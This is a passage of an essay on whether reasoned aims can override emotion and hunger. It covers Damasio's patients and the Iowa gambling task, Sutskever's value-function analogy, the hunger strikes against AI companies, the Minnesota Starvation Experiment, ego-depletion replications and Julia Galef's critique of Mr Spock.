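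Damasio gives the example of another patient with ventromedial damage, whom he offered two dates for his next appointment, a few days apart. The man spent most of half an hour going through the reasons for and against each date, including his other engagements and the likely weather. When the researchers told him to come on the second date, he said "That's fine" and left. Damasio thinks a healthy person would have felt bored or embarrassed and just picked one. That's plausible, but the man may also have lost some ability to judge when more thinking is worthwhile, and that ability may not be emotional.

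Damasio applies the same idea to willpower, which bears on the control reading. He argues that people accept surgery, jogging and graduate school because the thought of the later benefit brings a good feeling that outweighs the present unpleasantness. This is close to Hume's view that a calm passion restrains a violent one. If Damasio is right, people who lose emotion should get worse at resisting immediate temptation, because they lose the feelings about the future that would have held them back.

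### The Iowa gambling task

Antoine Bechara, a researcher in Damasio's laboratory at the University of Iowa, designed a card game to test this. A player gets $2,000 in play money and four decks of cards, and tries to win as much as possible. Every card pays something, and some also carry a loss. The game ends after 100 cards, but the player doesn't know that and isn't allowed to take notes.

| Deck | Gain per card | Losses in every ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
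|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | five, adding up to $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | one of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | five, adding up to $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | one of $250 | +$250 |

Decks A and B pay twice as much per card, which makes them look better. But at these rates, a player who took all 100 cards from A and B would lose $2,500, more than the loan, while one who took all 100 from C and D would win $2,500.

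In *The somatic marker hypothesis* (2006), Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence reviewed the experiments that followed. In 1994, Bechara and colleagues compared six patients whose damage included the ventromedial cortex with 44 healthy people. The healthy players gradually moved to the good decks, while the patients kept preferring the bad ones. Healthy players also improved with practice, but Elliot failed again when he repeated the game. According to Damasio, Elliot was trying to win, considered himself cautious, and could say at the end which decks were bad.

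Two years later the group measured skin conductance in seven patients and 12 healthy players. Everyone reacted after winning or losing money. The healthy players also began to react before they picked a card, and reacted more strongly before picking from a bad deck. The patients did not react before picking.

In 1997 the group interrupted the game every ten cards to ask the players what they understood. The ten healthy players began to favour the good decks, and to sweat before choosing from the bad ones, while they still could not say which decks were which. About three of them played well without ever fully working the game out. Three of the six patients did work it out but still played badly.

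These last three patients, half of the six, are the best evidence in the series that knowing what to do isn't enough to make someone do it. But three people is a small sample, and many healthy smokers and gamblers also know what they ought to do and don't do it.

The Iowa group described the patients as having "myopia for the future", meaning that immediate gains attracted them regardless of later losses. A simpler possibility was that losses didn't bother them. Bechara tested this by reversing the game, so that every card carried a loss and some also brought a gain. Damasio wrote in 1994 that Elliot and other patients played this version about as well as healthy people. But in a 2000 study described by Dunn and colleagues, patients also did badly on a reversed version. The later result fits the myopia explanation better, because the good decks in that version had larger immediate losses,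 which would put off a short-sighted player.

### What the players knew, and when

Tiago Maia and James McClelland, psychologists at Carnegie Mellon University, suspected that healthy players knew more than the Iowa group had found with open-ended questions. In 2004 they asked 20 healthy people more detailed questions after every 20 cards. Players who chose well could nearly always report knowledge that justified their choices, and players overall described the better strategy more reliably than they followed it. Another 20 people answered only the original questions and played just as well, so players probably hadn't learned how to play from the detailed questions.

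This matters because a player's knowledge that deck B is bad may be what makes her sweat before touching it, in which case the sweating need not have helped her choose.

The Iowa group replied the next year in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (2005). Bechara, Damasio and colleagues said that their theory was about emotional signals, whether or not the player is conscious of them or of the facts. Dunn and colleagues consider this a retreat from the group's earlier emphasis on unconscious signals. But the Iowa group also asked a good question: if knowing that a deck is bad makes people sweat, why didn't the patients who knew it sweat?

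Maia and McClelland (2005) suggested that the injury could stop patients from sweating and also make them choose badly, without the first failure causing the second. Ventromedial cortex connects to the parts of the brain that control sweating and heart rate, and separately to the striatum, a deeper structure that helps select actions. An injury could cut both routes. They also disputed the claim that bodily reactions came before players knew which decks were good. In the 1997 experiment, healthy players had their first hunches at about the 50th card on average, and there was no statistically significant evidence that they reacted more strongly to the bad decks before then. By the 50th card, at least 80% of the players in the 2004 study already knew which decks were good.

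Later work on healthy people has mostly gone against the idea that bodily reactions guide the choice. In one study that Dunn and colleagues describe, 96 students played a version of the game, and only the most successful third reacted more strongly before choosing from the bad decks. The middle third learned to play reasonably well without this stronger reaction. In another study, the experimenters changed the payoffs so that the good decks had the biggest wins and losses, and players then reacted more strongly before choosing from the good decks. Damasio's group answered that a marker can be positive as well as negative. That is consistent with the theory, but it means that a jump in skin conductance alone doesn't show whether the reaction discourages the choice or encourages it.

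Fernie and Tunney (2013), in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, questioned players every ten cards while recording their skin conductance. Players began to show partial knowledge at around the 20th card, but their skin conductance before a choice didn't differ between good and bad decks at any stage. *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* (2023) reports a similar null result in a game whose odds changed during play. *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task* (2025), a review, concludes that conscious knowledge may guide players more than researchers first thought.

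Damasio's supporters can still argue that skin conductance is a crude measure and that feelings might show up in other ways. *Emotion-based learning* (2014) adds that Maia and McClelland's questions measured what players could explain but not how they felt about the decks. Both points are reasonable, but neither is evidence that bodily feelings guide the choice. Dunn and colleagues concluded that the hypothesis needed more empirical support to remain tenable, although they found the evidence on which brain regions are involved reasonable.

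### Unlearning a good deck

None of this explains why the patients lose. They may lose because of the order of the cards, which *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* sets out in full. Deck B pays $100 on each of its first eight cards, with no losses, but the ninth card brings a $1,250 loss. After eight cards from B, a player has won $800, compared with $400 for eight cards from D. She has good reason to think B is the better deck, and has to change her mind after the loss.

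Psychologists call this reversal learning, and people with ventromedial damage are often bad at it. To test whether this difficulty could explain the results, Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah shuffled the decks to remove the early advantage of A and B. Maia and McClelland report that the patients played this version about as well as healthy people. If the patients' problem was a lack of somatic markers, they should have failed here too, since they still had to learn from experience which decks were bad.

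Bechara and colleagues replied that dropping a choice that used to pay requires a "stop" signal, which they consider emotional and therefore a somatic marker. They added that many of their patients, like Elliot, do very well on the Wisconsin test, which also requires people to drop a rule that used to work. Maia and McClelland answered that the Wisconsin test requires a different kind of change, such as switching from sorting by colour to sorting by shape, and that this depends on another part of the frontal lobes.

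For the card game, reversal learning seems the better explanation, because it predicts that shuffling will help. Calling the stop signal emotional defends the hypothesis only if there is independent evidence that the signal involves emotion. But reversal learning explains much less of Elliot's life. He may have stayed too long with a bad business partner because he was slow to give up on something that had once looked promising. It's hard to see how the same problem could keep him undecided for a whole afternoon about how to file some papers.

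### An investment game that the patients won

The Iowa researchers also helped conduct an experiment in which such patients did better than healthy people. In *Investment Behavior and the Negative Side of Emotion* (2005), Shiv, Loewenstein and colleagues gave each participant $20 and 20 chances to invest a dollar. Participants who declined kept the dollar. If they invested, the experimenter tossed a coin, and they either lost the dollar or received $2.50.

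Each $1 investment returns $1.25 on average (half of $2.50), which is better than keeping the $1. Someone who invests every time has only about a 13% chance of ending up with less than the original $20. Yet many people turn down such bets. For example, most will refuse an even chance of winning $200 or losing $150.

The researchers compared 15 patients who had damage to areas involved in emotion with 19 healthy people and with seven patients who had damage to a part of the frontal lobes that isn't involved in processing emotion. Eight of the 15 had damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, which overlaps with the area damaged in Elliot. Three had damage to the amygdala, and four had damage to regions that register the state of the body.

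| | Emotion-related damage | Healthy | Other brain damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds invested | 83.7% | 57.6% | 60.7% |
| Rounds invested after a loss | 85.2% | 40.5% | 37.1% |
| Rounds invested after a win | 84.0% | 61.7% | 75.0% |
| Average final amount | $25.70 | $22.80 | $20.07 |

All three groups invested often at the start. The healthy people and the comparison patients then became more cautious, especially after losing, while the patients with emotion-related damage kept investing as often as before.

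The final amounts overstate the difference. Each investment is worth 25 cents more on average than keeping the dollar, so people who invest in 83.7% of rounds should finish with about $24.20 on average, and people who invest in 57.6% with about $22.90. The comparison patients should have finished with about $23 but were unlucky with the coin. The investment rates are better evidence than the final amounts, and they differ considerably even though the groups were small.

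The patients' success in the coin game doesn't establish that they reasoned more clearly because fear didn't distract them. Shiv and colleagues mention that all 15 had already done badly on the Iowa gambling task, which is a card game. In both games, they tended to keep taking risks after losing. This was right in the coin game, because one toss doesn't affect the next, but it was a mistake in the card game, because past losses were the only way to find out which decks were bad. A person who simply learns little from losses would behave this way in both games, whether or not the cause is emotional.

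Shiv and colleagues also note that the investors knew the odds, whereas the card players had to discover them. They say they don't know whether this is why emotion helps in one case and hurts in the other. The two explanations are closely related, since someone who already knows the odds has less to learn from what just happened.

A feeling can also help or hurt depending on what it makes a person do. The man who couldn't choose between two dates had driven to the laboratory the day before on icy roads. He watched the driver ahead of him skid, panic, brake and slide into a ditch, and then he drove calmly over the same patch. Most people would have had to fight an urge to brake. He already knew the right response and only had to carry it out, so having no fear was an advantage. But analysis couldn't settle the choice between two nearly identical dates, and some impatience would have been useful.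 Damasio thinks that a pilot landing in bad weather needs to be free of feelings that disturb her attention to the instruments, but still needs enough concern for her passengers to keep the larger goal in mind.

People with this kind of damage had an advantage in the coin game, but they typically lose their jobs and their friends, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business's (2005) account of the study. The card game results also don't support trusting one's gut about everything. Somatic markers, if they exist, come mostly from experience of reward and punishment, so there is no particular reason to expect them to be accurate about a disaster that has never happened.

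### Sutskever on emotion as a value function

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, brought up a case like Elliot's in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. They were discussing what in human life might correspond to pre-training, the stage where an AI model learns from a vast amount of text. Sutskever recalled reading about a man whose emotional processing had been destroyed by a stroke or an accident. He was still articulate and did fine on tests, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions.

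Sutskever suggested that emotions might affect something like a human "value function". The term comes from reinforcement learning, in which an AI system tries things and receives a score. In the simplest version, the score arrives only at the end, so a system that takes thousands of steps to solve a problem learns nothing until it has finished. A value function is a running estimate of how well things are going. For example, a chess player who loses a piece for nothing knows she has made a mistake before the game ends. Sutskever tentatively suggested that evolution built emotions into this estimate in people, and that this may be partly why people are effective.

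The story resembles Elliot's, except that Elliot's damage was caused by a tumour. It also describes a more complete loss of emotion than Damasio did, since Elliot still had brief flashes of anger. The half hour spent choosing between appointment dates is a better documented example of indecision over small matters than the choice of socks.

The skin conductance results fit a value function rather well. The patients reacted when they won or lost money, but not when they were about to take a card from a bad deck. That is roughly what one would expect if they still registered rewards but could no longer estimate them in advance. Reversal learning fits too, because a person who is slow to revise her view of a deck has a value function that updates badly. But Sutskever's comparison could then be right about the value function but wrong about emotion, since Maia and McClelland's explanation involves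 learned values and doesn't require feelings.

It also needs some qualification, because several patients could say which decks were bad. They had an accurate estimate in some form, but it didn't govern their choices. And Sutskever said that evolution hardcoded the role of emotion, whereas Damasio thinks people are born with basic preferences, such as avoiding pain, and acquire most of their markers through upbringing and experience.

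Later in the interview, Sutskever said of training AI systems that anything one can do with a value function one can also do without it, "just more slowly". The man with the appointment book might fit that description, but Elliot doesn't, because he had years to learn from his failures and kept making similar ones.

### What the patients still had

Elliot's case doesn't settle the argument between Hume and Kant over whether reason alone can move someone to act. His mood was flat, but he still had desires. He wanted to win the card game, started businesses, collected junk and remarried. On the Humean theory of motivation, a desire need not come with any feeling, so his flat mood doesn't show that reasoning alone moved him to do these things. His indecision and inability to run his life don't show that reasoning alone can't move anyone either, because a Kantian can say that the injury also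 damaged his reason.

The Kantian would have a point, because naturally occurring injuries don't follow the boundaries between mental abilities. The ventromedial region contains nearly a dozen distinct areas, according to Maia and McClelland, and Elliot had also lost much of the white matter inside his right frontal lobe. Damasio himself suggested that Elliot might have had a subtle problem with working memory, which would make it hard to hold several options in mind long enough to choose between them. Two of the patients with amygdala damage in the investment study also had severe memory loss, although leaving them out didn't change the results.

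These patients had fewer feelings than other people but just as many desires, so they were not pure reasoners. Missing emotion also can't explain everything they did badly, because their brain damage impaired other abilities that help people learn from experience and make decisions.

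## Hunger, and how far a reasoned aim can hold it in check

Damasio's patients had weaker emotions than other people, so their cases can't show how well a healthy person resists a strong urge. Hunger strikes are better evidence, because a striker has to resist the drive itself when eating would end the discomfort. A couple who use contraception, by contrast, satisfy a drive while avoiding its usual result. Hunger is therefore a demanding test of the control reading, the claim that a reasoned aim can hold back a drive.

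### The strikes of September 2025

On 1 September 2025 Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. He was 45, a father of two and an experienced protester. According to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025), he had fasted for 14 days in 2022 to press the mayor of Miami-Dade County to declare a climate emergency. On 5 September Michaël Trazzi, 29, started a strike outside the London offices of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Denys Sheremet came from Amsterdam two days later to join him.

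Waite (2025), in *Meet the protesters staging a hunger strike to prevent AI ‘catastrophe’*, reports that Trazzi had worked in AI for three years, focusing on safety, before he began making films and interviews about it. Sheremet had dropped out of a master's degree in AI because he decided that the main problem was companies racing to build human-level systems, which his technical work would not fix.

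In *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned*, Reichstadter called on Anthropic's managers, directors and employees to stop what they were doing immediately and do everything in their power to end the race to general AI. He also said he would continue the strike until the chief executive, Dario Amodei, met with him. Trazzi asked for much less. He wanted Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, to say publicly that the company would halt work on its most advanced models if all the other major AI companies in the West and China did the same. He told Waite that he had looked for a request that would make the world better but that Hassabis might also agree to within a couple of weeks.

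Trazzi stopped after about a week, when he fainted and two doctors advised him to end the strike. Sheremet carried on for a time without him. Reichstadter lasted 30 days. Neither company responded, according to *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026), so he ended his fast without the meeting he had said he would wait for. Futurism reported that Trazzi later helped organise a demonstration of nearly 200 people outside Anthropic.

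There has been at least one more strike. Elliot Callender, 22, began fasting outside Anthropic in late November 2026 and was on his tenth day on 2 December (Pho, *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, 2026). His main demand is that the company stop working on recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. He listed eight conditions, any one of which would end the strike (TechSpot, *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day*, 2026). Some concern Callender himself, who will stop if his health declines past limits he has set or if he finds a better use for his time (Davis, *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening*, 2026).

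### What the strikers said moved them

The three hunger strikers of 2025, Reichstadter, Trazzi (in *Hunger strike 2 this time in front of DeepMind*) and Sheremet, began with much the same argument. Each wrote that "we are in an emergency" and that experts were warning that the race to build more powerful AI endangered everyone's lives, including those of "our loved ones". This is ordinary reasoning. It has premises, and people can dispute it if they think the experts are wrong or that a hunger strike won't slow anybody down.

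They also talked about feelings and loyalties. On the sixteenth day of his strike, Reichstadter said in *Day 16 hunger strike Guido Reichstader interviewed*, "I can't live with myself if I let the society sleepwalk into disaster." He added that he had to do everything he could to ensure a world for his children. Trazzi said he was there partly to help an ally. Sheremet pointed out that Hassabis had signed a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and thought his actions should match it.

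Mikhail Samin, who is also worried about AI, argued that the strikers felt powerless and had picked a protest that suited the feeling, without working out how it would change anything. Trazzi replied that he didn't feel powerless and had thought a lot about whether the strike would do good. He later offered a 22-minute documentary as his fuller answer in *The hunger strike to stop the AI race*. Trazzi's choice of a small demand supports his reply, since a man who only wanted to express despair would have had no reason to consider what Hassabis might accept. Samin's criticism applies better to the demand that Anthropic stop immediately, though a protester may ask for more than he expects to get in order to draw attention.

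Reichstadter also said that many people he met in the street agreed at once that AI was going to "end up killing us all". If he described them fairly, the belief alone presumably didn't move them to do much. A Humean would say they lacked a strong enough desire, and a Kantian that they had never concluded they ought to act. A third possibility is that they didn't really believe it.

All three men went without food for days or weeks because they had decided to, which shows that they could override their hunger for that long. They did so without the drive disappearing, at least in Trazzi's case. On the fourth day of his strike he told Waite that he was hungry and tired, though also "energised" by people's support. But all three volunteered, and one had been on a hunger strike before, so their strikes are little evidence of how many other people could do the same. Prolonged fasting can also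 kill, however determined the faster is, and Trazzi ended his strike because of a faint and medical advice.

### Six months of hunger in Minnesota

Nobody tested the strikers' mood or thinking while they fasted. The best evidence on how hunger affects these is still the Minnesota Starvation Experiment, which began in November 1944. The Allies expected to find huge numbers of starving people as they liberated Europe, and the physiologist Ancel Keys wanted to learn how best to feed them back to health. His 36 volunteers were healthy young men who were conscientious objectors. Many wanted to help the victims of the war, so they too had a reasoned aim in enduring hunger.

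*One Page in the History of Starvation and Refeeding* describes how Keys's team observed the men on a normal diet for 12 weeks, underfed them for 24 weeks, and then gave them more food, at first in limited amounts. The men lost up to a quarter of their body weight. There was no separate comparison group, but the researchers could compare each man's later condition with his condition in the first 12 weeks.

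The men's personalities began to change within two months, according to *Similarities and differences regarding acute anorexia nervosa and semi-starvation*. The men, who had been good-humoured, became irritable, depressed and apathetic. Some sulked or lost their tempers, and a few had violent urges. They found it hard to make decisions or concentrate, and they spent more time alone because company had become too tiring. They also became preoccupied with food. Many years later, a participant quoted in *Verifying Feighner’s Hypothesis* said he hadn't expected the effect on his mind, especially "the total occupation with the idea of food".

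Most of this went away when the men ate properly again. *Might Starvation-Induced Adaptations in Muscle Mass, Muscle Morphology and Muscle Function* reports that their depression scores on a standard personality questionnaire rose sharply during the underfeeding and returned to normal as they regained weight. Hunger is therefore a much more likely cause than boredom or the strain of living in an experiment, because the men were still in the experiment when they began to recover.

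Four of the 36 men left the study because of what the researchers called an experimental neurosis. The other 32 finished, which took impressive self-control, but they had help. After some of the men broke the diet, Keys stopped the men from going out alone, so that each had a companion to keep him from temptation.

The men kept to the diet, the one thing they had promised to do, with companions watching, but they lost some control in other parts of their lives. *Does Hunger Contribute to Socioeconomic Gradients in Behavior?* describes impulsive spending sprees, angry impulses and heavier smoking.

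More surprisingly, the men's scores on intelligence tests hardly changed, although they felt that their concentration, comprehension and judgement had got worse. Hunger seems to have altered what they thought about more than how well they could think when given a problem. This gives the belief reading only slight support, because someone making up his own mind about a distant danger has to think of the right question himself, and a hungry man may not do that even if he can still pass the test.

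The volunteers were all men, ate something every day, and were hungry for far longer than any of the AI protesters, so we can't infer Reichstadter's state of mind from theirs. Morgan reports that Reichstadter first worried about AI as a student, long before he stopped eating, so hunger can't have produced his view of it. Hunger could have affected later decisions, such as when to start eating again.

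### Visceral states and the hot-cold empathy gap

In *Out of Control* (1996), the economist George Loewenstein groups hunger, thirst, pain, sexual desire, drug cravings and strong emotions together as "visceral factors". Each feels good or bad in itself and changes how much a person wants other things. A hungry man wants food more and cares less about his book, his friends and next year. His attention narrows to whatever would relieve the hunger.

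In Loewenstein's view, the effect of hunger and other visceral factors on behavior depends on their intensity. People deal sensibly with mild hunger by having lunch. As a visceral factor gets stronger, they start to act against their own interests, often knowingly, and have to struggle to stop themselves. At the extreme they may not make a decision at all, as when an exhausted driver falls asleep at the wheel. Hunger is probably easier to resist than exhaustion. Ten Irish republican prisoners died on hunger strike in 1981, so even extreme hunger does not always make people eat.

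Loewenstein also argued that people are bad at predicting what they will want in a different bodily state, which psychologists call the hot-cold empathy gap. In a "cold" state, such as just after lunch, people underestimate how strongly hunger will affect them later. In a "hot" state, such as hunger, they expect to keep wanting what they want now, which is why it is a bad idea to buy the week's groceries while hungry.

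Read and van Leeuwen tested this in *Predicting Hunger* (1998) with 200 office workers in Amsterdam. They asked each worker to choose a snack for the following week, either healthy, such as an apple, or unhealthy, such as a chocolate bar. Some would get the snack just after lunch and others in the late afternoon, when they could expect to be hungry. The researchers also varied whether people were hungry when they chose. The table shows the percentage who chose an unhealthy snack.

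| | Will be hungry next week | Will be full next week |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry when choosing | 78% | 42% |
| Full when choosing | 56% | 26% |

People can reasonably choose different snacks for next week depending on how hungry they will be when they eat. Today's hunger shouldn't affect that choice, because it will have passed by then. Yet it made a difference of 22 percentage points among workers who would be hungry when they ate and 16 among those who would be full. When the snacks arrived, everyone could choose again, and many who had asked for fruit took the chocolate.

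The Amsterdam study relied on the time of day to make people hungry, which is a weakness because people are also more tired in the late afternoon. In *Symmetry in Cold-to-Hot and Hot-to-Cold Valuation Gaps*, Fisher and Rangel (2014) instead controlled when people ate, then asked them to bid money for snacks. Hungry people bid about 20 cents too much for a snack they would eat when full, and full people bid about 19 cents too little for one they would eat when hungry. This supports the same conclusion with a better method, though it isn't an exact replication. The errors are modest, and nobody has established that they grow in proportion when hunger lasts for weeks.

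This gap makes it hard for people to judge their self-control when they aren't under pressure. Kant's witness was sure that he could refuse to lie under threat of death, but he was presumably not in danger when he said so. In *The Restraint Bias* (2009), Nordgren, van Harreveld and van der Pligt found a similar problem when they offered people a reward for returning a snack uneaten a week later. People who had just eaten chose more tempting snacks than hungry people did, and were more likely to eat them.

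It also suggests a remedy, which is to decide in advance and make the decision hard to reverse. Callender's health limits, for example, protect him from his own determination. A person who decides beforehand when to stop doesn't have to rely on judgement that hunger, or pride in having lasted so long, may have changed. Like Loxton's pill, this is an indirect kind of control.

### The fuel that probably doesn't run out

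Roy Baumeister and colleagues (1998), in *Ego Depletion*, proposed that every act of self-control draws on one limited supply, so using it on one task leaves less for the next. For about fifteen years, many psychologists accepted this as the reason self-control fails. In the best-known experiment, 67 students who had skipped a meal sat in a room that smelled of fresh chocolate biscuits. Some were allowed the chocolate, and others had to leave it alone and eat radishes. Afterwards they all worked on puzzles that, unknown to them, had no solution. The radish eaters gave up after about 8 minutes. Those who had eaten chocolate lasted about 19 minutes, and a group who had seen no food lasted about 21.

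Hundreds of experiments followed. Hagger and colleagues combined 198 tests in a 2010 review and found an average effect of *d* = 0.62, where *d* is the difference between two groups' averages measured in standard deviations. At that size, the average person who had already exerted self-control did worse than about 73% of those who hadn't. Some researchers thought the fuel for self-control was blood sugar. If so, hunger strikers should be exceptionally bad at resisting food.

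But journals tend to publish experiments that find an effect, so the average of published results can be large even if the real effect is tiny. In 2016 Hagger led a replication in which 23 laboratories agreed on the procedure and analysis in advance. With 2,141 participants, the effect was *d* = 0.04, and the data were compatible with no effect (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.15).

Baumeister objected that the tiring task, which involved looking for the letter "e" in words under an awkward rule, was a poor test of his theory. Kathleen Vohs, who had worked with him on ego depletion for years, then led a larger project with procedures that experts on the effect had helped select. Her team's results, published in 2021, showed an effect of *d* = 0.06 across 36 laboratories and 3,531 people, again not statistically significant. Another project that year, by Dang and colleagues, found a small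 but statistically significant effect of *d* = 0.10 across 12 laboratories and 1,775 people.

There may be a small effect, then, but not the large one described in textbooks. This removes one popular reason for thinking that a reasoned aim can hold out only briefly against a drive. It doesn't show that people can hold out indefinitely, because the experiments lasted minutes and mostly used dull computer tasks. The Minnesota volunteers did get worse at controlling themselves over several months, but they were also getting hungrier and more depressed, which could explain the change without assuming that self-control uses up a fuel.

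### Changing the feeling as well as the behaviour

The strikers and the volunteers kept themselves from eating but stayed hungry. Changing the feeling itself through reasoning would be more impressive. Psychologists have studied this mostly with emotions, and the method they have studied most is reappraisal, deliberately reinterpreting a situation so that it feels different. A nervous speaker might tell herself that the man frowning in the front row is concentrating.

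*Dealing with Feeling* (Webb, Miles and Sheeran, 2012) combined 306 experimental comparisons of ways to regulate emotion. Reinterpreting the situation had an effect of *d* = 0.36, which means the average person who did it changed their emotion in the intended direction more than about 64% of those who didn't. Looking at the situation from another person's perspective worked slightly better (*d* = 0.45). Trying to hide an emotion also had some effect (*d* = 0.32), but trying not to feel it had none (*d* = −0.04). People can therefore keep a straight face by deciding to, but to stop being upset they have to find another way of seeing what upsets them.

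An effect of 0.36 is useful, but it leaves most of the emotion in place. The experiments also tended to use upsetting films and pictures, which are much milder than real terror, and reappraisal may work least well when people need it most. Raio and colleagues (2013), in *Cognitive Emotion Regulation Fails the Stress Test*, taught people to reinterpret a picture that they had learned to associate with an electric shock. The next day, the technique reduced fear in people who had just held a hand in warm water, but not in those who had held a hand in ice water, which is painful and stressful.

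Hunger should be harder to reinterpret than fear. A hiker's fear can fade when she realises that the bear is a tree stump, but a hunger striker's body still needs food, whatever he thinks about AI companies. Thinking can still change what the hunger means to him. He may come to see it as proof that he is doing his part, and mind it less.

### What the hunger lost to

Hume held that only a passion can oppose a passion, so he would not have described Reichstadter's month without food as a victory of reason over biology. Reichstadter's own words offer support for Hume's view, including expressions of love for his children and dread of having done nothing. On this account, motives like these outweighed his hunger, and he used reasoning to decide where to sit and what to ask for.

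If "the stronger motive" just means whichever motive wins, nothing could count against this account, which is also the problem with Hume's calm passions. A better test is to ask what would have made him eat. If someone had convinced him in the second week that AI was harmless, he would presumably have gone home and eaten, so his reasoning was helping to sustain the strike, not just justifying a feeling. He would presumably also have gone home if he had stopped caring what happened to his children or anyone else. The strike therefore seems to have needed both the argument and the concern.

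A Kantian can accept all that and still ask where the concern came from. Reichstadter wrote that stopping the race was "the responsibility of all of us", which is the language of duty. When he said he couldn't live with himself otherwise, he may have been describing respect for a duty he had recognised, or he may have wanted to avoid years of guilt. He may not know which. We can't tell from the strike whether the motive reading is correct, just as we couldn't tell from the passenger's flight to Lisbon.

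The control reading doesn't depend on the answer to that question. The strikers and the 32 men who finished the Minnesota experiment are good evidence for it if "hold back" means controlling what one does. But if the phrase also means keeping the drive out of one's thoughts and moods, the Minnesota results are good evidence against it.

None of this shows whether the strikers are right about AI. Reichstadter showed the same determination over the climate in 2022, and people have starved themselves for contradictory causes. The love and dread that kept him in his chair aren't evidence against his argument either, since people can act from emotion and still be right about the danger, as a parent does who runs into a burning house to save a child.

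## Mr Spock and what the rationalist community says about emotion

Much of the early argument about AI risk took place in the rationalist community, the movement around LessWrong. In *Generalized Hangriness* (2025), the AI researcher John Wentworth complains that people associate the word "rationalism" with Mr Spock, the science officer in *Star Trek*. Spock is half human and half Vulcan, and Vulcans live by logic and suppress their feelings. If rationalists wanted to be like him, they would hold the crudest form of the claim that reason can override emotion and biological drives.

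The rationalist community's best-known writers reject the motive reading, because they think people's goals come from what they care about. They accept the control and belief readings with conditions, but disagree about whether a person should suppress a misleading feeling, change it or listen to it. It is less clear whether rationalists do what these writers recommend.

### Galef's Straw Vulcan

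Julia Galef gave the standard rationalist account of Spock in a 2011 talk, which *Communicating rationality to the public* transcribes. She took her title, "The Straw Vulcan", from TV Tropes, a website that catalogues storytelling conventions. A Straw Vulcan is a character whom scriptwriters present as logical so that the audience can watch logic fail. Galef listed five principles that such characters follow and argued that each is irrational because it either leads to false beliefs or defeats the character's own goals.

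Spock expects everyone else to be rational. When his shuttle crashes on a planet with hostile aliens, he has the crew show off their superior weapons so that the aliens will flee. The aliens get angry and attack. The more emotional Dr McCoy blames Spock's "precious logic", but Galef thinks Spock wasn't logical enough. He had met plenty of people who didn't behave as he thought they should, and he ignored that evidence.

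Spock also won't judge anything until he has all the information. When a black blob appears on the ship's screen and the crew fall ill, he tells Captain Kirk that he has no analysis because the data are insufficient. Galef replies that more information isn't always worth what it takes to get it. It's worth paying an extra dollar for a much better sandwich, but not an extra $300 for a slightly better one. She makes the same complaint about the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who mocked rational choice by imagining a man who spends years calculating whom to marry, then finds that the woman he chose has married someone else. A man who really wanted to marry her would have taken the delay into account.

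Spock's third principle is never to rely on intuition. He calls Kirk's approach to chess illogical even though Kirk has just checkmated him. Galef thinks intuition works well for people with a lot of relevant experience, such as chess masters, and badly when it is based on something irrelevant. For example, she says a person's hunch about whether AI will cause a global disaster probably comes from fiction, which has many more robot apocalypses than stories in which everything goes in "a nice, boring, pleasant way". For dangers without precedent, she recommends slow, deliberate reasoning. This is good advice for anyone whose fear comes from films, though films can also make a real danger seem silly.

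Galef spent longest on the fourth principle, that a rational person has no emotions. She granted that Spock is partly right. Anxious people overestimate risks, for example, and people who feel they have lost control see patterns in financial data that aren't there and bet money on them. But Spock takes his goals for granted, and she argued that people have goals only because they feel positively about some outcomes and negatively about others. Someone who didn't care how anything turned out would have no reason to act, however well she reasoned. Even wanting to be rational means caring more about truth than about ignorance.

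That denies the motive reading, but it is a weak argument against Kant, who could agree that people act on what they care about and say that reasoning sometimes makes them care. If Galef uses "emotion" to mean just caring, she is repeating the Humean view. If she means feeling something, Damasio's patient Elliot is a problem for her, since he had plenty of goals and hardly any feeling. Galef cited another of Damasio's patients, who took about twenty minutes to choose between a pen and a wallet as a gift, then left a message asking to swap. She concluded that people decide by checking how they feel about each option. Later experiments have weakened that explanation.

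She was more cautious about how well people can control their emotions, saying that reasoning can change them but that this isn't easy and often takes time. A woman who is angry that her husband didn't ask about her presentation may realise that she never told him it mattered. Someone who starts to feel angry can strengthen the anger by dwelling on old offences or weaken it by remembering kindnesses. In cognitive therapy, patients write down the thoughts behind a feeling and then ask what evidence they have for those thoughts.

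Galef's most ambitious example was a person who likes lying on the couch but wishes to be more compassionate. By looking at pictures of refugees and imagining friends or family in their place, this person can gradually come to care about the refugees. Here reasoning helps produce a new motive. But the person began by wanting to be someone others look up to, so Hume could easily accept the example.

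The last principle is to value only what can be counted. When Kirk turns out to be alive, Spock says he is relieved that Starfleet hasn't lost "a highly proficient captain". Galef replies that there is no point in a proficient captain unless somebody cares about what he achieves, such as keeping people's friends alive. Real people share this misunderstanding. One of Galef's friends once said she was trying to be less rational, meaning that she wanted to relax and enjoy sunsets.

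### How often Spock is right

For her book *The Scout Mindset* (2021), Galef searched every *Star Trek* transcript she could find for words such as "odds", "probability" and "definitely", and checked whether Spock's predictions came true. Jackson reports in *Expert says Spock is a 'caricature' of rationality* that events Spock called impossible happened 83% of the time. In general, the more confident he was, the more likely he was to be wrong.

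Galef judges forecasters by their calibration. When a perfectly calibrated person is 70% sure of each of a set of claims, 70% of them are true, and events they call impossible never happen. Spock is so poorly calibrated that his crew could have made money by betting against his predictions.

In *Spock vs Holmes* (2021), the neurologist Steven Novella blames the scriptwriters rather than Spock's method. Announcing terrible odds was an easy way to create tension before the heroes beat them, and the writers did it so often that Novella stopped worrying when he heard them. He is surely right, and Galef says something similar when she calls Spock a straw man. Her count therefore reflects how the scripts were written, and we can't use it to judge whether a real person who suppressed all emotion would make better or worse predictions than anyone else.

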